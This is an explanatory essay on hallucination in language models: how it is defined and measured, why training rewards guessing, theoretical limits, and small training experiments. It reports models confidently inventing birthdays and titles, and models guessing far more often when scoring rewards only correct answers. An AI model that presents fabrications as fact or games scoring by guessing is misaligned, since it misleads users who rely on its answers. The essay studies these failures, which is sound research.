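# Reducing Hallucination in Language Models by Training for Logical Reasoning and Honesty

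## What the proposal claims and how hallucination is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts. Researchers call this hallucination. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. They also asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title and a wrong year, and two also gave the wrong university. All three titles sound plausible for a machine-learning researcher, so a reader who did not know the answer would have little reason to doubt them.

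Definitions of hallucination differ slightly. Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also count content that no external evidence supports, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes output that is unfaithful to the context given to the model. Taken together, these definitions describe a hallucination as a plausible statement that is false or unsupported and that the model presents as fact. "Perhaps March, but I don't know" would be a bad guess about Kalai's birthday but not a hallucination, because the guess is not presented as fact.

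The birthday answers are knowledge errors because the model lacked the fact. In the same paper, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials when asked "How many Ds are in DEEPSEEK?" This is a reasoning error, because the question contains the letters and the model drew a bad inference from them. Alansari and Luqman give another example, the answer 50 to "5+5x5". Li, Fu and colleagues (2025) organize their survey, *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models*, around this distinction. They call the two types knowledge-based and logic-based hallucination, but caution that these do not cover every cause.

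It does not cover well the questions that a model should have challenged. Alansari and Luqman imagine someone asking who first travelled to Mars, and a model replying "Sarah Collins in 2022". They correctly classify this as fabrication, but the model's first mistake was to accept that anyone had gone. Incomplete questions cause a similar problem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, with no context, in a follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The replies were a statistical term, an investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all wrong. Kalai and colleagues remark that a reliable human assistant would have admitted ignorance or asked for more context.

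### How training leads to confident falsehoods

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Large models almost never misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. The article gives the example of pet photographs, which an algorithm can learn to sort into cats and dogs but which no algorithm, however advanced, could sort by the animal's birthday. Kalai and colleagues formalize this intuition in theorems about how often a pretrained model must err.

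Everything after pretraining goes by the name of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model prompts paired with the answers they would like and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make such answers more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can do the checking. In its plain form it gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A ternary reward sets separate values for a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, which means declining to answer because the model does not know or because the question has no answer. (Refusing a dangerous request on safety grounds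 is a different matter, since there the model may know the answer perfectly well.)

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. It started as a prompting trick, but developers now train models, known as reasoning models, to produce it. Reasoning training is fine-tuning or reinforcement learning meant to improve multi-step reasoning, usually on problems with checkable answers. A chain of thought can help a model count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, for example. Language models receive text in chunks, in this case D/EEP/SEE/K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out in its chain of thought, checks each letter and reliably counts one D.

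### Two claims

The proposal to train hallucination away joins two claims that are easy to run together.

- **The reasoning claim:** better logical reasoning and critical thinking let a model catch its own falsehoods.
- **The honesty claim:** training for honesty makes a model say so when it does not know.

Both claims are testable. If the reasoning claim holds, a model should make fewer false statements after reasoning training than before it, on questions unlike those it practised on. Li and colleagues argue for expecting this, at least for logic-based errors, because a model that breaks a problem into sub-goals or hands the arithmetic to a calculator has fewer chances to make an invalid step. The case is weaker for knowledge errors, because a model can't infer a stranger's birthday from general knowledge. At most, reasoning could lead the model to notice that it has no source for the date.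 That helps only if the model then says so, which is what the honesty claim is about. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also collects contrary evidence from studies in which reasoning models hallucinate more than other models and have more trouble recognising unanswerable questions.

A model that answers "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates, but nobody would use it, so a fair test of the honesty claim has to rule it out. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) therefore follows Confucius in defining an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows and admits ignorance on those it does not. Training that achieves this should replace wrong answers with abstentions and keep most of the right ones. This requires some usable signal of the model's uncertainty. The relevant property is calibration,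 which is how closely the confidence a model states or implies matches how often it is right. A calibrated model that is 70% confident in each of a hundred answers gets about seventy of them right.

Either claim could be true without the other. Better reasoning might lead a model to more correct answers while it still gives confident, made-up answers to the remaining questions. Or the model might start to acknowledge which questions it can't answer, with no improvement in its reasoning.

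### Honesty, accuracy and truth-seeking

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy in a way that testers can measure. A model is honest if its statements match its beliefs, and accurate if its beliefs match the facts. Testers ask the model a question in a neutral prompt to find out its belief, ask again in a prompt that pressures it to deceive, and compare the two replies. By these definitions, a model that repeats a false date it learned in pretraining is honest but inaccurate. *Truthful AI* (2021) had made the same distinction, observing that any system that makes many statements will sometimes be wrong, whereas complete honesty may be achievable.

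It is hard to define what a model believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that researchers can only sometimes tell from a system's internals what it treats as true, and that otherwise honesty has no operational definition. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang and colleagues rely on behaviour instead, counting an answer as known if the model answers the question correctly. They also assume that when a widely used model gets an ordinary trivia question wrong, it is more likely making something up than reporting a false belief. That seems right for birthdays but doubtful for popular misconceptions, which may appear thousands of times in a model's training text. They restrict the assumption to general knowledge for this sort of reason.

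Truth-seeking is different from honesty. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines a chatbot in 1543, trained largely on church texts, that is asked whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. A dishonest chatbot concludes that he probably is but denies it for fear of angering a clergyman. An honest one may also deny it, because it has absorbed the Pope's view. A truth-seeking chatbot recognizes that astronomical observation is better evidence than papal authority and answers that the theory may be true, depending on how well it predicts. The post defines truth-seeking as the ability to challenge one's own learned beliefs through reasoning, which is close to critical thinking as the term is used in the reasoning claim. Honesty training alone would not correct a chatbot that sincerely believes the Pope's view.

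Truth-seeking may not be a single skill. The post measures several aspects of it, including confirmation bias, inconsistent beliefs and parroting common wisdom, and reports that training on one aspect seldom helped with another. In about half of the tests outside the training conditions, the training had no benefit or did harm. The post describes this work as stage-setting and inconclusive, but the results give some reason to doubt that training on logic puzzles will teach a model to think critically in general.

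### How to count wrong answers

Suppose two models are asked the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 500 right and 450 wrong, and abstains on 50. Model B gets 450 right and 110 wrong, and abstains on 440.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers out of all questions) | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 45% | 11% |
| Wrong answers out of all responses that were not correct | 90% | 20% |
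| Right minus wrong, per 100 questions | 5 | 34 |

A is the better model by accuracy, the measure usually reported, but B is much better by the measures in the other rows. A gave wrong answers to 450 of the 500 questions it did not get right, while B gave wrong answers to 110 of 550. Compared with A, B has 50 fewer right answers and 340 fewer wrong ones. So A is preferable only to someone for whom a wrong answer does less than about a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good (50 divided by 340).

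The third and fourth rows follow AA-Omniscience, a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe. It put 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics to each model, without search or other tools, and instructed the model to answer only if confident. A second language model graded the replies. Write *c* for the number of correct answers, *p* for partially correct ones (right but not at the requested level of detail), *i* for incorrect ones and *a* for abstentions. Then:

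net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

With *p* at zero these give the figures for A and B. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, keeps both definitions.

Other sources define "hallucination rate" differently. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it reports that its model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. OpenAI's hallucination rates are therefore 75% and 26%, while the AA-Omniscience denominator gives about 99% and 33% for the same answers. Both calculations are legitimate, but comparing a rate from one with a rate from the other is misleading, since the 26% and the 33% describe the same gpt-5-thinking-mini answers.

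The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate can also be the same for models that produce very different numbers of falsehoods. A Model C with 900 right answers, 90 wrong ones and 10 abstentions would have a rate of 90%, exactly that of Model A, with a fifth as many falsehoods. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly rather than abstaining when it lacks the right answer, but not how often it lacks the right answer, so it needs to be read alongside accuracy. The net score combines the two, but the relative weight it gives to right and wrong answers is arbitrary. If a model has probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1, which beats the zero for abstaining only when *q* is above one half. Kalai and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that this threshold does not suit every use, since errors are more tolerable from a homework helper than on a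 sign stating the capacity of a lift. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would score 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. All of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

Scores also depend on the questions. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were hard for leading models, and they caution against generalizing their results to other question sets. When Artificial Analysis removed saturated questions for version 1.1, most models' net scores fell even though the models had not changed.

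Totals are not enough to judge a training method, because they don't show which answers changed. Yang and colleagues track each question before and after training. Suppose B is Model A after honesty training, and B's 440 abstentions consist of 50 questions that A answered correctly, 340 that it answered wrongly and the 50 on which it already abstained. B then withholds 50 of the 500 answers that A got right, which Yang and colleagues would call an over-conservativeness score of 10%. Of the 500 questions that A did not get right, B abstains on 390, a prudence score of 78%. The totals could be the same if B had lost 150 of A's correct answers and gained 100 others, which would be a much worse result.

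### What each kind of evidence can establish

A theorem holds for every model that meets its assumptions, including models not yet built. It can show that a remedy must fail or that an incentive favours guessing, but only measurement can show how large the effect is in a particular chatbot.

Training experiments give the best evidence about causes. Researchers take one model, change the reward or the training examples, and compare the result with a control that differs in nothing else. These experiments are usually small. Yang and colleagues worked with Llama 2 chat models and 8,000 trivia questions, and their results may not hold for a much larger system. Comparisons of existing models, such as a model before and after its developer's reasoning training, are closer to the systems people use but less controlled. For example, Kalai and colleagues compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on letter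 counting, and they conclude that R1 is the better model for the task only on the assumption that the two had similar training data.

White-box analysis studies a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) and weights as well as its output. One common tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property, such as the truth of a claim, from the activations. A successful probe can show that the activations contained information about the truth when the model stated a falsehood, which counting wrong answers cannot show. But the model may not use that information when it answers. To find out whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the answer changes.

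Measurements of released models show what users get, but they are poor evidence of why one model hallucinates more or less than another. A new release usually differs from the last in size, data and post-training at once, and outsiders rarely learn the details. Even a test that gives every model the same questions leaves much uncontrolled. Kalai and colleagues warn of this in their 2026 trial of four leading models, which they ran on default settings, without tuning or adjusting for cost.

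## What theory says reasoning and honesty can and cannot fix

A language model would state some falsehoods after pretraining even if every sentence in its training text were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this in their 2025 paper by relating the task of writing true statements to the task of recognising them. Their 2026 paper in *Nature* keeps the theorem and adds experiments on scoring.

### Writing and recognising true statements

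Kalai and colleagues call the recognition task Is-It-Valid. A classifier is given a statement such as "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" and labels it as valid or an error. Half of the statements come from the training text and are valid. The other half are a random sample of all plausible errors. Misspellings like "Greatings" are easy to catch, but a classifier that was not trained on any text that mentions Mia Holdner can only guess whether the birthday is right.

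A language model assigns a probability to every text, so it can double as a classifier. Write V for the set of plausible valid statements, E for the set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| for the number of statements in each. The model counts as accepting a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The theorem is then:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that a statement the model generates is false, and err_iiv is the share of statements that the model mislabels in the recognition task. The term |V|/|E| is often tiny. For birthdays, each person has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio is about 0.005. The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output and the share of the training text that lie above the 1/|E| threshold.

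Suppose a model mislabels 20% of birthday statements and δ is 0.01. Then at least 38% of the birthday statements it generates are false, since 0.40 − 0.005 − 0.01 = 0.385.

The factor of 2 arises because errors make up half the test. Each error is equally likely to appear, so accepting a false statement adds only 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. But the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err. Rejecting true statements leads to falsehoods less directly. Suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 30% of the training text, which adds 15 points to err_iiv. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output also lies below the threshold. At most |V| true statements lie there, and the model gives each a probability of 1/|E| or less, so they make up very little of that 30% and the rest must be false.

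The argument therefore needs δ to be small. Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak measure of calibration, and compare it to checking whether it rained as often as a forecaster predicted on days when the forecast chance of rain was above some threshold. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It penalises a model according to how low a probability the model gave each piece of real text, and if output above the threshold were too common or too rare, scaling those probabilities down or up would reduce the penalty. In OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this account.

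The theorem also assumes that the questions a model gets are distributed like those in its training text. Kalai and colleagues admit this is unrealistic but expect even more errors where the assumption fails.

A model can escape the bound by giving up calibration in this sense. If it learns to say "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday, err falls and δ rises, because the model now abstains more often than its training text did. Abstaining this way is not dishonest. The model no longer imitates the text, but its confidence in the answers it does give may still be accurate. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue, contrary to a common view, that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates,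 but it is not a general-purpose chatbot.

### Facts that appear once

The theorem gives a number for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, and that number depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. The right answer to each question about an arbitrary fact is random and independent of the others, so learning one person's birthday doesn't help with another's.

The reasoning is based on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose someone reads a million birthday notices, and 20% of them concern people who appear in no other notice. Then about 20% of further notices will concern people new to the reader. The same applies to a base model trained on those notices, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that it should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

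The 20% is a rounded figure. If sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples and |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the exact result is:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

This lower bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 364 wrong dates per person, the minimum error rate is about 18% less δ for 100 million examples, and about 8% less δ for one million. The bound is close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate barely above sr when N is large. They report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the relationship between hallucination, facts seen once and calibration.

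Nearly every country's capital appears more than once in a large training text, so the guaranteed minimum error rate for capitals is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But a low minimum does not guarantee few errors. Most references also appear many times, because authors publicise their books and articles, yet invented references are a notorious kind of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

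### Which errors reasoning can remove

Some errors come from a poor model rather than from missing information. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two words before it. In both "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the two words before "her" or "his" are "out of". A trigram model therefore makes the same prediction for both sentences and is wrong at least half the time across the two, however much text it was trained on. A model that also uses the earlier words can avoid this error.

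Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is an error of this type, and a reasoning model avoids it by spelling the word out. Reasoning makes the model a better classifier of letter counts, which lowers err_iiv and therefore the theorem's lower bound on err.

For a birthday that is missing from the training text, err_iiv does not change, because neither the prompt nor the model's weights contain the date. Real facts are seldom quite as arbitrary as those in the theorem. A model might infer someone's likely decade of birth from their career, which can narrow the range of plausible answers but won't provide the day and month.

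Kalai and colleagues list other causes of error, and reasoning should help with only some of them. They mention the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may get wrong if it has rarely seen anything like it. Working through it step by step ought to help. No feasible amount of reasoning will decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so the right answer there is "I don't know". It is harder to predict whether reasoning would correct misconceptions copied from the training text. It could expose one if the model has also learned facts that contradict it, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes error-free text.

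In its article on the 2025 paper, OpenAI argues that greater accuracy will not end hallucination because some real-world questions have no available answer, whatever a model's size or its ability to search and reason. Web search, for example, can supply a missing birthday only if the birthday is on the web. How a model responds to such questions depends on whether guessing is rewarded.

### When guessing pays

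Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 60% chance of being right is then worth 0.6 points on average, a blind guess among four options is worth 0.25, and "I don't know" is worth 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

A penalty for wrong answers changes that. Let *t* be the confidence below which a model ought to abstain, and set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*) points, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. If the model has probability *q* of being right, a guess is worth on average:

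*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *q*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *q*)*t*, which simplifies to *q* − *t*. So answering has a positive expected score only if *q* is greater than *t*. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and the guess at 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average value of a guess at 60% confidence |
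|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

(The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds, but the 2026 paper has the correct figure.) Giving *t* points for an abstention and none for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, and training rewards can use the same arithmetic.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in some versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, and doing so in the tests that developers already compete on. They object to relying on separate hallucination tests because the existing tests would outweigh them. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". On the exception, WildBench, an unhelpful reply may score 3 or 4 points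 out of 10, while a fair reply containing hallucinations may score 5 or 6.

They tested the proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced errors but also accuracy, which fell from 71% to 61% for Gemini and from 49% to 36% for Grok. A developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the method. When the question stated a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, the same method raised all four models' scores, with Gemini's rising from 0.46 to 0.55.

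Another of their comparisons shows how little a model gains by guessing under the usual scoring. In ordinary conditions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. When told that only correct answers counted, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points and errors by 55.9, so only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right. Abstaining on those questions was sensible unless a wrong answer does almost no harm.

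Stating the penalty is not enough to make models guess sensibly. With penalties of 3 and 9 points in the prompt, all four larger models scored below zero when they answered without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains well under an open rubric may still misjudge the stakes in an ordinary conversation. Scoring answers only as right, wrong or abstained also leaves no room for a useful partial answer such as "sometime in autumn".

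The incentive argument is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show how much of a given chatbot's hallucination comes from developers' pursuit of accuracy scores. Establishing that would take a training experiment.

### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

Kalai and colleagues' theorem concerns what a model has learned. In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) prove a limit that holds regardless of how much a system knows or how long it reasons. They define consistent reasoning as answering every wording of the same problem correctly. For example, someone who can say who is taller when told that John is 178 cm and Lisa is 179 cm should also be able to answer when Lisa's height is given first.

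The main example from Bastounis and colleagues is a patient, Jen, who needs a total dose of 1 from two chemotherapy treatments as quickly as possible. If the treatments deliver 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should have two seconds of the faster one and none of the other. The numbers in such a problem can be worded in many ways, such as "1/2", "1 divided by 2" or "the number that this computer program calculates", where the program prints better and better approximations. Bastounis and colleagues show that if each problem has only one wording, some AI answers every problem correctly. But an AI that accepts every wording and always answers must get infinitely many problems wrong, even with unlimited time and memory.

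In simplified form, the trick is to build the AI's own code into the question. Let one treatment deliver exactly 1/2 per second, and define the other rate by a program that simulates the AI as it works on this very question. While the simulated AI is still working, the program prints 0.5. Once the AI commits to an answer, the program shifts its later approximations slightly above or below 0.5, whichever makes that answer wrong. An AI that always answers has to commit at some point, so it always falls into the trap. (Jen would hardly notice, since her treatment takes almost exactly two seconds either way, but the durations are still wrong.)

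An AI that may say "I don't know" can avoid this. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for the same problems there is an AI that takes any wording and a time limit, then either gives a correct answer with a proof or gives up. If the problem has a single right answer, the AI will always find it given a long enough time limit. It needs the limit because it can confirm that it knows the answer by finding a proof, but has no general method for determining that further thought would be useless. Computability theory calls problems with this one-sided property Σ1.

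Here, more thinking time turns some "I don't know" replies into correct answers, but only the option to abstain prevents false ones. The paradox also limits self-checking, on which the reasoning claim relies. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no checking program can reliably tell whether the AI's answers are right, even when given one correct solution, because the problem may have others. No checker that uses randomness can do better than a coin flip on every input.

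This paradox is compatible with a scoring threshold that presupposes 75% confidence. The paradox concerns guarantees that hold for every possible input, including questions designed to defeat the AI. A threshold only requires a model to be right often enough on the questions it actually receives, and a model can be right on three quarters of those while failing every question designed to defeat it.

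### Why the paradox does not settle the matter for present models

The theorem requires a system that always answers and accepts questions of any length, so it doesn't apply to existing chatbots, which sometimes abstain and have a maximum input length. Bastounis and colleagues argue that a truly human-level AI could not have such a maximum, since a person with a scrollbar could find the last digit of a string of any length. That may be true of an idealised AI.

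The guaranteed trap is also long, roughly the length of the AI's own program plus at most 3,300 characters if the programming language is MATLAB. For a model with 600 billion parameters, like DeepSeek-V3, the question would be hundreds of billions of characters long. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the trap needs only the part of the code that handles arithmetic, and that an AI will typically fail on much shorter questions too. The first point is weak for a neural network, which has no separate file for arithmetic. To support the second, they report that ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude each solved one version of the chemotherapy problem and got another wrong. But a chatbot can fail at arithmetic for many reasons, so these failures are not evidence that the paradox is the cause.

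Bastounis and colleagues conclude that today's chatbots cannot be trustworthy until they implicitly compute an "I don't know" function, which separates the questions they can answer from the rest. By "trustworthy" they mean never wrong. A developer can cut false answers from 40% to 5% without meeting that standard.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, is more careful and does not claim that current models reason consistently in the theorem's sense. He treats the paradox as one of three findings that point to the same remedy, calibrated abstention. The other two are experimental. Yin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning for reasoning makes models more likely to call tools they do not have. Suleymanov and colleagues found that when a safety procedure flags sensitive passages, GPT-5 rewrites them, while smaller models cut the text by 50–73%. He interprets all three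 as cases where a system has to commit to an answer or action when it shouldn't. He concludes that rewarding abstention in benchmarks is necessary but not sufficient to make models reliable.

The three findings support reform less strongly than their number suggests. Suleymanov and colleagues studied what models do when a policy forbids the natural answer, which is closer to a safety refusal than to admitting ignorance, and Ravikumar himself excludes such cases from his scoring. The theorem requires an "I don't know" function but doesn't address leaderboards. Most of the case for reform therefore rests on the incentive to guess, which Kalai and colleagues had already described.

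Ravikumar would add to their proposal by publishing rankings over a range of thresholds, since no single penalty suits every use. In the 2024 SimpleQA results he uses as an example, GPT-4o came second of eight models by accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1 point. With a penalty of 2 points, o1-preview dropped from first place to fifth, and Claude 3 Sonnet, which had abstained on 75% of the questions, came first. A program that never answered would have beaten all eight at both penalties. He also wants abstention rates broken down by language and population group, because a model might abstain more for Swahili speakers than for English speakers on equally difficult questions, and an overall average would not show the difference.

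Ravikumar considers the objection that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have already improved abstention through post-training, without any change to the benchmarks. He grants that this has narrowed the gap, but replies that reasoning training still worsens abstention on AbstentionBench, a set of tests with many unanswerable questions. He also conjectures that honesty training helps only where a model can detect its own uncertainty. If so, it would not help with questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly.

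That is plausible, but it doesn't show that benchmark reform is necessary. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained often and so scored below o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, so a developer can evidently accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors. Ravikumar says he would change his mind if post-training alone, without changing the scoring, brought the error rate below 10% on a test of questions that are unanswerable in the circumstances, such as asking a model with no clock for the current time. He concedes that this test is only a stand-in for the harder case, in which the answer exists but the model is confident in a wrong answer. His proposal also covers only questions with short, definite answers, and he leaves open how to score abstention in a long report or a conversation.

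## Experiments that train better reasoning to reduce false statements

The experiments that support the reasoning claim build on process supervision, which Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it gives the same score to a sound solution and one in which two mistakes cancel out. Process supervision trains a second model, called a process reward model, to score each step, and rewards correct steps as well as correct answers.

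What counts as a correct reasoning step is usually clear in mathematics but often unclear elsewhere. Sathish (2026), in *Pramana*, objects that process reward models check steps without a settled standard for what makes a step valid. Some later experiments require the reasoning to follow a particular logical form, while others reward steps that agree with a source of facts. The difference matters because a gain from rewarding true statements is not evidence that better logic reduces false ones.

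### Training on causal graphs

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, trained models to write out a causal graph before answering, a method they call CDCR-SFT. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. For example, rain makes people carry umbrellas and makes streets wet, so the graph has arrows from rain to umbrellas and to wet streets but none between those two, which shows that taking away the umbrellas would not dry the streets.

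The researchers started from CLADDER, a set of causal questions with known answers and graphs. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each question with its correct graph in formal notation, and the model wrote a description of the variables and arrows, a chain of reasoning that refers to them, and an answer. If the answer still disagreed with CLADDER's after several attempts, they reviewed the example by hand or discarded it. This left 6,357 examples. They then shuffled the order of the nodes and arrows about four times per example to produce the 25,368 examples that the paper reports, so that figure overstates the variety of the data. The automatic check covered only the final answer, so reasoning with a faulty step could enter the training set if the answer was correct.

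Li, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on these examples and 10,000 general instructions, then tested them on eight tasks from three benchmarks. On CLADDER questions whose graphs and stories were held out of training, Llama-3.1-8B reached 95.33%, against 72.88% for the best of five prompting methods and 94.8% for humans. On WIQA, which asks how a change would affect a process described in a paragraph, three of the four models improved by only about 3 percentage points, or six or seven questions out of 212, while the fourth, Baichuan2-7B, rose from 33% to 50%. The training therefore taught the models to answer CLADDER's type of question very well, with limited transfer to another causal test.

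The evidence on hallucination comes from HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a hallucination. It contains pairs of dialogue replies, answers and summaries. One version in each pair is factual and the other includes incorrect or unverifiable information, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. Li, Shen and colleagues sampled 500 pairs for each of the three tasks.

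| Accuracy on HaluEval | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained on graphs, reasoning and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 45.0% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.3% | 43.7% | 48.5% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 47.0% | 42.1% | 50.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% | 49.1% | 51.7% |

The paper reports an improvement of 10% in its abstract and up to 11% in its conclusion. These figures depend on comparing the trained Llama model with self-consistency, which samples several chains of thought and scored only 43.4%. Compared with the best prompting method for each model, the gains range from 0.2 to 4.9 points. They also start from scores no better than guessing. Random guessing on 1,500 items would score between 47.5% and 52.5% about 95% of the time, and only the Llama model scored above that range after training.

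Even a high score on HaluEval would not show that a model writes fewer falsehoods. The test resembles the recognition task in Kalai and colleagues' theorem, which sets only a minimum rate of errors in generated text. A model may therefore judge someone else's sentence correctly and still invent a birthday when asked for one. HaluEval also doesn't measure whether a model abstains when it should.

The third column of the table comes from an ablation, which removes part of a method to see what that part contributed. Fine-tuning on only the CLADDER questions and answers, without graphs or reasoning, raised Llama's CLADDER score to 87% but lowered its HaluEval score by 7 points. The full method beat this version on HaluEval for all four models, by 2.6 to 10 points. The training used no factual reward, so this is modest evidence that learning to reason can help a model recognise falsehoods.

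The result is weaker evidence for the graphs themselves, because the full training examples add both a causal graph and a long piece of reasoning from a much stronger model to the answers-only examples. Li, Shen and colleagues did not include a control model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's ordinary prose reasoning about the same questions. They offer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as a comparison, since it is a Llama model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning data. With a plain step-by-step prompt, it scored 43.6% on HaluEval, below both the CDCR-SFT version of Llama and the original Llama with the same prompt (48.7%). But it was trained on different questions, so the subject matter could explain the gap.

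The models whose causal graphs improved more with training also gained more on HaluEval over the best prompting method, which is some evidence that the graphs help. GPT-4o-mini graded the graphs that each model drew before and after training. Mistral's improved most, followed by Baichuan's, Llama's and the distilled model's. With only four models, the matching order could easily be a coincidence.

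### Training on a classical form of argument

Sathish took the required form from Navya-Nyaya, a school of Indian logic that combines rules of inference with rules about where knowledge comes from. The model has to work through six phases. It classifies the doubt, lists its evidence as perception, inference, comparison or testimony, and argues in five-part syllogisms that each state a general rule with an example. It then assumes the opposite of its conclusion and looks for a contradiction, checks for five fallacies, and labels the result as definitive knowledge or as a hypothesis that needs verification.

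For example, suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each own one of three pets, a cat, a dog and a fish. Alice doesn't have the cat, and Bob has the dog. The model should list these two clues as perceived facts and infer that Alice has the fish. To test this, it should assume she doesn't. She would then have either the cat, which the first clue rules out, or the dog, which Bob has.

The experiment is very small. In the first stage, Sathish fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 20 hand-written examples, and in the second stage an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on 55, holding back a fifth of each set for validation. The second stage took 17 minutes and cost about 71 cents. The resulting model answered all ten test problems correctly, but a model that could solve only three quarters of such problems would also get all ten right about one time in 18.

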